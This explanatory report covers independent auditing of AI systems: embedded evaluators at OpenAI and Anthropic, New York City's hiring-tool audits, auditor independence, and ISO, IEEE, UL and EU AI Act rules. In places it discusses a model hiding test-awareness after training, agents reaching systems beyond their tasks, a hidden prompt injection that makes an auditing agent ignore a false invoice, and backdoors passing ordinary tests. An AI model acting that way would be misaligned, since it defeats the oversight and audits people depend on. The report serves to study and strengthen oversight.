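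Access does not guarantee a useful result, the concern of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In the experiments with planted behaviours, examiners with better tools often did no better than those without them. An embedded team also needs enough time, the right skills and a clear question.

### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each:

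| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should examiners look at? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; the model's alignment, or whether it behaves as intended | At least these three |
| How should they get information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should it last? | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
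| When should it happen? | When the developer chooses; at regular intervals; after certain events; unannounced | Continuously, with targeted inquiries after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What should the public see? | Nothing; a statement that the assessment took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
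| Who should hear about serious concerns? | No set procedure; a senior safety employee; the board or another oversight body; the government | The senior employee, then the board or its equivalent |

The three subjects in the first row are a minimum. For monitoring, examiners would check which agents the monitors cover, whether the monitors detect harmful behaviour, and whether a person reviews the alarms in time. For security controls, they would test whether agents can reach systems or computing power that their tasks don't require. Charnock and colleagues don't know of anyone who has tried an embedded assessment of these controls.

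To assess alignment, examiners would test versions of a model saved during training as well as the final one, because some warning signs can appear partway through and later become hidden. During one stage of training of OpenAI's o3, for example, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. If later training teaches a model to stop mentioning such thoughts, examiners who test only the final version may not detect them.

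The recommendation for a continuous presence follows from how quickly these systems change. A company may give its agents new tools or a new monitor the week after an examiner leaves. Other industries have similar arrangements. For example, the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. Charnock and colleagues accept that fixed periods are easier to plan and that few organisations could supply permanent teams today. They therefore suggest periodic reviews as a temporary substitute. However, a company can prepare for a scheduled review, and unannounced reviews are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a secure laptop.

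The last row addresses a gap in the Anthropic placement. METR's public account describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix the faults. Under the proposal, a named senior employee would have to oversee the response, and the company would publish the recommendations it accepts, a timetable for them, and its reasons for rejecting any others. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a route to the government for serious concerns that a company leaves unresolved, but they recognise that this could discourage companies from volunteering.

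### Leaks and security

A company that admits outsiders may lose valuable secrets or give an attacker a way in. After three workshops in late 2025, Hurel and colleagues identified seven kinds of risk, drawing on the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project. The last column of this table covers how each risk changes when examiners work on site with safeguards like those Charnock and colleagues describe.

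| Risk | What could happen | Effect of working on site |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Lower, if examiners use company devices and cannot take copies away |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model | Possibly higher, because examiners see and overhear more |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model or its safety controls | Lower, if access is read-only |
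| Safety bypass | Someone gets the model to ignore its safeguards | Little change, though the company can log every attempt |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake makes sensitive material public | Lower for files, higher for conversations |
| Stolen credentials | An attacker uses an examiner's password or key | Lower, if the credentials work only on company devices |
| Access that outlasts the job | An old account stays open and someone misuses it | Lower, if the company closes accounts when the examiners leave |

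Deeper access generally brings greater risk, but Hurel and colleagues found no simple division between safe black-box access and dangerous white-box access. Even someone who can only ask a system questions might collect enough answers to train an imitation of it. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's API. This suggests that refusing access to examiners would not remove the risk, since any customer can ask questions.

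The closest example to an outside examination is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta gave copies of the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta could not take the copies back, but an examiner who uses the model on the company's own computers does not need a copy.

Most of the other examples in the RUSI paper concern criminals, competitors or employees, not examiners, and Hurel and colleagues say some of the threats are hypothetical. The paper is therefore better evidence for careful controls than for keeping examiners out. Employees already know more secrets than most examiners would, and many can move directly to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that examiners should have to wait before taking such a job, just as some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

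Strict controls can also damage the examination. If a company's staff escort the examiners everywhere and read all their notes, the examiners may find it hard to pursue a suspicion about the company. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company grant any relevant request for access unless it gives the examiners a specific reason for refusing.

### Cost and legal risk

The work can grow quickly. In the OpenAI inquiry, the time on site tripled, nine researchers had to answer questions during an unusually busy period, and the analysis used about $400,000 in API credits. A permanent team would need more resources, especially staff time. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would save some of that time.

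A company may save money if embedded examiners find a serious weakness early. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". But nobody knows how many such incidents examiners would prevent, so it is too early to say whether the savings would cover the cost of the examiners.

The shortage of qualified people may be a bigger problem for examiners than funding. An organisation that places its best staff in one company's office has fewer people to test other companies' models.

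Companies have some reason to fear lawsuits, since a US court once ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that examiners warn the company about any such order, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. They accept that much of the risk will remain, because an examination that could never reveal anything damaging would provide little assurance. While examinations are voluntary, companies that agree to them take on a risk that others avoid. Laws requiring outside audits would reduce this disadvantage.

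### Dependence on the host

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it depended on the company for transcripts, computing power and staff time, and it will need permission to come back. In its account of the inquiry, METR says it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions. It still stands by its substantive claims.

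The earlier pilot involved similar compromises. METR objected to redactions only when it considered them fairly important, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. This matters more than leaving out weak claims, which careful authors do anyway, because a customer or regulator might well want to know which company monitors its agents best, and METR was one of the few organisations with enough information to tell them.

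These admissions make METR's reports more credible in one respect, because readers can allow for the pressure. But readers cannot tell how much it affected the reports, because there are no versions written without this concern to compare them with.

Several measures could reduce the pressure. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the examiners and having colleagues outside the company review the findings. The agreement could also bar the company from suing examiners for work within its terms, and preserve their right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for several organisations to work in each company and to be open about where they disagree. It also says examiners should have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends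 on their findings.

None of these measures fully removes examiners' dependence on the company as long as it can choose them and decline to invite them back. Rotating examiners also requires more qualified examiners than there are now.

### What companies allow examiners to publish

METR had more editorial freedom in the pilot than under some of its earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. The four companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, but only as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

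The companies still had considerable control over the report's contents. Each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR publicly disclosed these changes only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved some of its information for release. This option may have made companies more willing to take part, but it also means that readers cannot tell whether the four companies in the report were the only ones examined.

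OpenAI had broader rights over the August report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 short extracts, down from more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed figures and details it considered commercially sensitive. The report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

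That statement is useful, but it covers only the questions METR had agreed to answer. One redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. The redaction may have made little difference to an account of what the agents did in July, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know why they did it. The effect of training was outside the inquiry's scope.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside examiners ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk-assessment staff. He proposed that a company could redact information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. These grounds are narrower than OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information. They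 could still lead to disputes, because a finding about a serious weakness can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues would let the examiners keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), says that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

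The right to approve a report is a much stronger power than the right to redact it. Readers may see that something has been redacted, but a company that refuses approval can stop the whole report. Companies do not seem to need this right to protect trade secrets, since Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in METR's pilot without a right to approve the public report. Companies may treat new evaluators differently because they do not yet trust them, which experience could correct. This treatment also puts new evaluators in a weak position, because they need published work to build a reputation.

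Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported around the same time that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid many questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's promise.

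## Who does the examining: surveys of auditors and the record of mandatory audits

Few organisations could do what METR did at OpenAI and Anthropic. A full examination of a deployed AI system calls for at least five kinds of expertise:

- machine learning, to design tests and judge what a score means
- security, to find out what the system's agents can reach and who can reach the weights
- hardware and compilers, to find faults like the one that made Claude's most likely word disappear
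- the field of use, such as employment law for a hiring tool or medicine for a diagnostic one
- audit method, to draw samples, keep evidence and compare it with stated criteria

One person rarely has all five, and the bodies that offer them have different strengths:

| Kind of body | Examples | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | METR, Redwood Research | Knowledge of the most advanced models | Small staffs, and they need the developer's permission |
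| Government institutes | The UK's AI Security Institute, Kenya's AI Safety Institute | Public money and permanent teams | Very unequal resources |
| Accounting, certification and specialist audit firms | Deloitte, Holistic AI, BABL AI | Audit method, and staff for routine work | The client usually chooses and pays them |
| Academics | University research groups | New methods and freedom to publish | Often limited to public information |
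| Journalists | ProPublica, The Markup | They choose their own targets and reach the public | Little inside access, and legal risk |

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, sort auditors by their relationship with the company being audited. First-party auditors are its own staff, second-party auditors are contractors, and third-party auditors have no contract with it. This definition of "third-party" is stricter than ordinary usage. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise counts the "big four" accounting firms as second-party auditors when they work for a developer. The third-party label can matter commercially. Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, marketed a study of its software as a third-party audit. Many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

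### What auditors report about their work

For their 2022 study, Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and 90 of the 152 were in the United States. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it covers a period when auditors mostly examined hiring tools, facial recognition and similar systems.

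7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most built their own. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, but only seven provided any documentation and four provided results. Confidentiality agreements with clients often prevented disclosure.

No in-house auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of contractors and 50% of outsiders did. The groups were small, with only 12 in-house auditors, 16 contractors and 11 outsiders. Access also did not guarantee that companies would act on an audit. About 65% of auditors had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the company never made.

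Legal risk discouraged both outside auditors and companies. A journalist who scraped data from websites worried about prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even though one federal court had ruled that the Act did not cover research into algorithmic discrimination. Companies worried that learning of a problem through an audit would make them liable for it, and several interviewees said that company lawyers preferred not to know.

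For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, whom they found mainly through their own professional networks. (A later summary, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, gives a total of over 400 tools.) The largest groups were 184 tools for setting or managing standards and 116 for measuring a system's performance. Only 8% of the standards tools included any code or data, and many were statements of principle. Just 12 tools gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and two helped them communicate their findings.

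For-profit companies had built three-quarters of the access tools, and this worried some of the people who needed them. Auditors often had to explain the purpose of a study before getting access, which let the company prepare. One interviewee complained that companies usually admit only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Auditors could instead collect data from outside, using custom programs that broke whenever a website changed. One journalist still preferred this, and called inside access a potential "trap" because the company controls what the auditor sees.

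### Who controls the equipment

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still depend on someone else's computers. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say an independent evaluator must be free to choose methods and publish findings without undue influence, be able to run and repeat the tests, and have enough continuity to keep doing so. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it.

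Adan and colleagues applied this framework to 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025. Ten tested models or benchmarks, and two reviewed other people's evaluations or evidence. Only two projects were rated highly independent, and both controlled their design and resources. One was a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used about 20 hours of grant-funded chip time. Projects that controlled only their design were rated partially independent at best. For example, the African research community Masakhane designed its own benchmark, Uhura, but used free credits from OpenAI to test the company's models. The researchers acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly built into their definitions.

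The study also covered three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the UK led the test, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. Canada, a much richer country, has no record of running models in any of the three tests either, so national income alone doesn't explain how the work was divided. The records don't show whether either institute wanted a larger role.

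### New York City's compulsory audits

Most of the examinations described so far were voluntary. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, made one kind of audit mandatory from July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. They must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, post a summary of results on their website, and tell candidates in the city that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

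The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which the auditor calculates for each sex and racial or ethnic group and for combinations of them:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

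The law also leaves much of the method open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors largely decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Employers have even more discretion over whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight could therefore consider itself exempt, while a competitor that gives the same tool's score more weight than anything else would need an audit.

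### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues argue that an investigator cannot tell which employers the law covers, so these figures do not show either that few employers use such tools or that most break the law. They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The second column below shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

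| Possible reason | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes |
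| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

A small number of posted audits does not necessarily mean few violations, because an employer that hides a bad result looks the same to outsiders as one that has no tool to audit. When researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them, a claim that nobody outside could check.

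Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. Several audit firms told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the posted reports did. Selective publication would produce this pattern, although the pattern does not prove that employers were selecting.

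### What the posted audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, wrote 56% of the reports. In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This percentage can't be compared with 9 out of 386 because it counts audits, and one audit contains many ratios.

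Some of the numbers had little connection with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of reports did so. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers then often can't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

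Missing information about applicants was more common, affecting 83% of audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter. Suppose an audit knows of *n* applicants from a group, of whom *s* were successful, and a further *x* applicants did not state their race or sex. If all *x* belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

If a group has 100 known applicants, 50 of them successful, and 100 more applicants whose group is unknown all belong to it, its selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If the most selected group has a rate of 50%, a reported impact ratio of 1.0 could be as low as 0.5. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of unknowns could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead divided the unknowns among groups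 in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but a rejected candidate who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was involved. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, summarises the findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. That department had reviewed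 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The department had not consulted the city's technology office or used its formal workbook for these reviews. It agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Better reviews of posted audits would still miss employers that do not post any.

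### When the audited company pays

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome, but the employer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Even an auditor with no such stake may therefore lose future clients if they are known for harsh reports.

Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, argue that AI policy has neglected what other industries learned about auditors whom the audited company selects, pays or employs. In financial auditing, the usual comparison, companies also pay their own auditors. But after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a public board to inspect audit firms, barred the firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to be replaced every five years. A committee of the company's board, rather than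 its managers, now hires the auditor.

Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to apply, whereas AI auditors have far fewer agreed criteria, so a client can more easily shop for a lenient method. One firm in the New York collection stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. That could be because the auditing was lenient, the tools were good, or clients did not post failed audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital are already shaping the market.

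Other proposed remedies go further than the rules for financial auditors. A regulator or an insurer could appoint and pay the auditor, or assign one at random. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested such a change in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. A judgement about an AI system is also harder to repeat than a measurement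 of smoke.

Publishing audits would help outsiders check the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public website. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents supported mandatory disclosure, but they were split almost evenly between publishing everything and publishing only the main figures. They ranked formal accreditation of auditors among their lowest priorities.

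### Grading independence on three scales

Rules about payment cover only one way in which an auditor can fail to be independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading three, each from 0 to 3:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the auditor is | The system itself or its operators | Another team in the same organisation | A separate organisation that the company pays | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays |
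| Technology shared with the audited system | The same model, safeguards and tools | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | A different model family, vendor and tools | No shared learned component, and a separate source of data |
| Strength of the evidence | The system's own account | The provider's logs | Signed records that an outside witness can show were not altered later | Records from attested hardware, or with a cryptographic proof |

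The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weak point is enough to let someone get an undeserved good report. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it uses the audited company's model to read the system's account of itself. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the second score can't exceed 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scales to an AI agent that compares a company's invoices with its orders and deliveries, and reports anything suspicious. Suppose the company's internal audit team checks the agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. If a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the first agent ignore a false invoice, the note will probably have the same effect on the second. If an employee has rewritten the logs, neither agent can detect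 the change.

Now suppose the company hires an outside firm. The firm uses another vendor's model and a conventional program that compares the documents by fixed rules, and all the records come from attested hardware. The scores are 2, 3 and 3, and the grade is 2. To reach 3, the company would need an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, but it could keep the same technology.

The researchers also estimated how many of the first agent's missed faults each audit would reveal. They assumed that each agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a cause that both agents share. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of what the first missed. If the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, the audit reveals

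0.6 × 9.9% ≈ 5.9%

of faults such as the hidden instruction, and none of the altered logs. The outside firm would reveal at least 77.3% of each kind of fault they considered. All these figures follow from assumptions and none is a measurement. Other plausible values moved the 5.9% to anywhere between 2.0% and 15.7%, and a less favourable assumption about the outside firm's tools lowered its worst result to 45.8%.

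The single grade can also be misleading. In the same calculation, an internal team with different technology and the strongest evidence (1, 3, 3) had a lower overall grade than an audit that scored 2 on everything, but did better in the worst case, 51.6% against 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three scores. The comparison depends heavily on how often an internal team would report what it finds, and the 2022 survey includes no figure for that.

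### AI tools as auditors

The scale for shared technology matters because auditors increasingly use AI themselves, as METR did when it had an OpenAI model read the records of OpenAI's agents. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. For *n* reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent opinions is about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between reviewers, ρ, is 0.5, even a thousand reviewers count as no more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, a correlation of 0.44. Those judges were rating generated text, so the figure may differ for audits. The same problem appeared before language models, in a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of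 a program from the same specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

AI judges can also be less reliable for some users than others. Adan and colleagues report that, in the joint test of AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had people who could read the Kiswahili answers, but it did not control the scoring tools.

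Experience in financial auditing suggests firms may not notice such weaknesses on their own. The UK's audit regulator found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence and flag possible problems, but a named person would have to sign the final opinion and have the authority to withhold it. For the most important checks, they prefer conventional programs where possible. A program that compares an invoice with an order can't be manipulated by a hidden instruction, though it will find only the kinds of mismatch its programmer anticipated.

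## Standards and laws for third-party examination

An auditor needs criteria for judging a system and enough access to apply them. Standards and laws can supply both. Some cover an organisation's procedures, others a product, and a few the model inside the product. For example, a company that sells a hiring tool has procedures for testing that product, which may run on a model that another company trained. Local Law 144 requires an audit of only the tool, and only for bias.

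### Certificates for an organisation's procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and dealings with suppliers. An organisation can leave some out if it gives reasons.

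Outside certification bodies, not ISO itself, certify organisations. The certification body reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether people follow those documents. If the result is satisfactory, the body issues a certificate, normally for three years, with a shorter check each year.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets rules for the certification bodies. It adds requirements on AI expertise and audit time to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of all kinds. The older standard also bars a certifier from consulting on the management systems it certifies. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, can accredit a certifier after checking it against these rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 42006 deal with who controls the auditor. This is one of their three scales, and the other two,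 shared technology and the strength of the evidence, get no comparable treatment. They also cite vaguer official guidance, a 2026 UK toolkit for public-sector AI that calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they must be.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives little information about any particular model, and the certifier doesn't have to run the model before issuing one. A company can find that its model gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of test conversations, record this, have the right manager accept the risk, and still conform, because the standard sets no maximum failure rate. Another company could be refused a certificate for poor records even if its model failed a hundred times less often. The certificate also covers a stated range of activities rather than a version of a model, so it stays valid when the developer replaces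 the model.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Seven months later, three faults in its routing, server configuration and compiler made Claude's answers worse for weeks. A well-managed company can still have a compiler bug, so the faults don't show that the certifier made a mistake. A buyer can reasonably take the certificate as evidence that someone at the company is responsible for investigating such faults, but not that there are none.

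### Standards for products

Standards for individual products come closer to what an engine inspector does. IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineers' association IEEE, covers the transparency of autonomous systems, from robots to software that makes medical recommendations. It defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 separately for five groups:

- users
- the general public
- bodies that certify safety
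- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

A system can score high for one group and low for another. For users, a low level requires little more than a good manual, while higher levels require the system to explain what it has just done, or what it would do in some other situation. For investigators, the score depends largely on what the system records and whether they can use the records to reconstruct an accident. Expert witnesses need those records too, along with evidence of how the company designed and managed the system. The 2005 Camry would have scored badly for investigators and expert witnesses, because restarting the engine erased the information they most needed.

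The standard doesn't set the level a product must reach. A developer can use it to write a specification, and a buyer or regulator can use it to set a minimum. It is easier to apply to records than to explanations. A chatbot can answer "Why did you do that?", but its answer is more text from the same network and may not describe the computation that produced the earlier reply.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. Its principal author was Koopman, the engineering professor who testified about Toyota's software. The developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. A claim such as "the car detects pedestrians at night" rests on narrower claims, and each of those rests on evidence such as test results. The standard includes long lists of prompts to help the developer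 check for hazards it may have forgotten. The developer also has to choose measurements that would show, once the product is in use, if any claim was wrong.

An assessor who is independent of the team that built the product, but who may work for the same company, then reviews the argument. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance, so the developer chooses the claims and the assessor judges whether the evidence supports them. This approach suits learned components better than a table of limits, because nobody has to specify what each weight should be. But it relies heavily on the assessor's judgement, since a persuasive argument may omit the hazard that eventually causes an accident.

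### Which systems need an outside examiner in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but in most cases the provider can do this itself. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's general label for products that meet its rules.

In June 2026, the EU deferred the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to begin in August 2026 for most of the uses that the Act lists:

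| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
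| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, under existing product-safety law | Generally the outside body that the product law already requires | 2 August 2028 |

A hiring tool may therefore need an outside auditor in New York but not in the EU. But the EU's rules cover far more than bias, and they require the provider to keep a file that the authorities can demand to see.

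Harmonised standards affect more than biometric systems. These are European technical standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, so an examiner can check a system against something more specific than the Act. The Commission wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, missed that date. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures to speed up the work and aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the Act's duties.

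The first draft to reach public consultation, prEN 18286, covers quality management. The committee wrote it instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 because ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks in pursuit of its own objectives, whereas the Act covers risks that a product creates for people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of the necessary work, but it can't use the certificate to prove that it complies with the Act.

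### What notified bodies and authorities can see

When a notified body does assess a system, Annex VII of the Act determines what it can see. The order matters:

1. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. The provider can offer this remotely, with security safeguards.
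3. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself.
4. It can get access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters, only by making a reasoned request after all other reasonable means have been exhausted and have proved insufficient.

Notified bodies that assess AI in regulated products have the same rights to data, tests and the model.

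This order protects trade secrets and suits some questions well. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to hidden layers added little for measuring a fairness gap, so a notified body with the test data and enough queries would rarely need the weights for that. The order is much less suited to finding hidden behaviour, because a system with a backdoor will probably pass every ordinary test, leaving the notified body no failed test to cite when it argues that the other means were insufficient. How much this matters will depend on how readily providers and courts accept a more general argument, for example that no number of queries could settle the question.

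A certificate under Annex VII lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products, and the provider can apply to renew it. In the meantime, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management and can test the system again. The provider must tell the body about any change that could affect compliance. This ongoing oversight is an advantage over a one-off audit, although a company that changes its harness every week would need an agreement about which changes to report.

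National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, have separate powers under Article 74. They get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their work. They can also see a high-risk system's source code if they make a reasoned request, access is necessary to assess whether the system complies, and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

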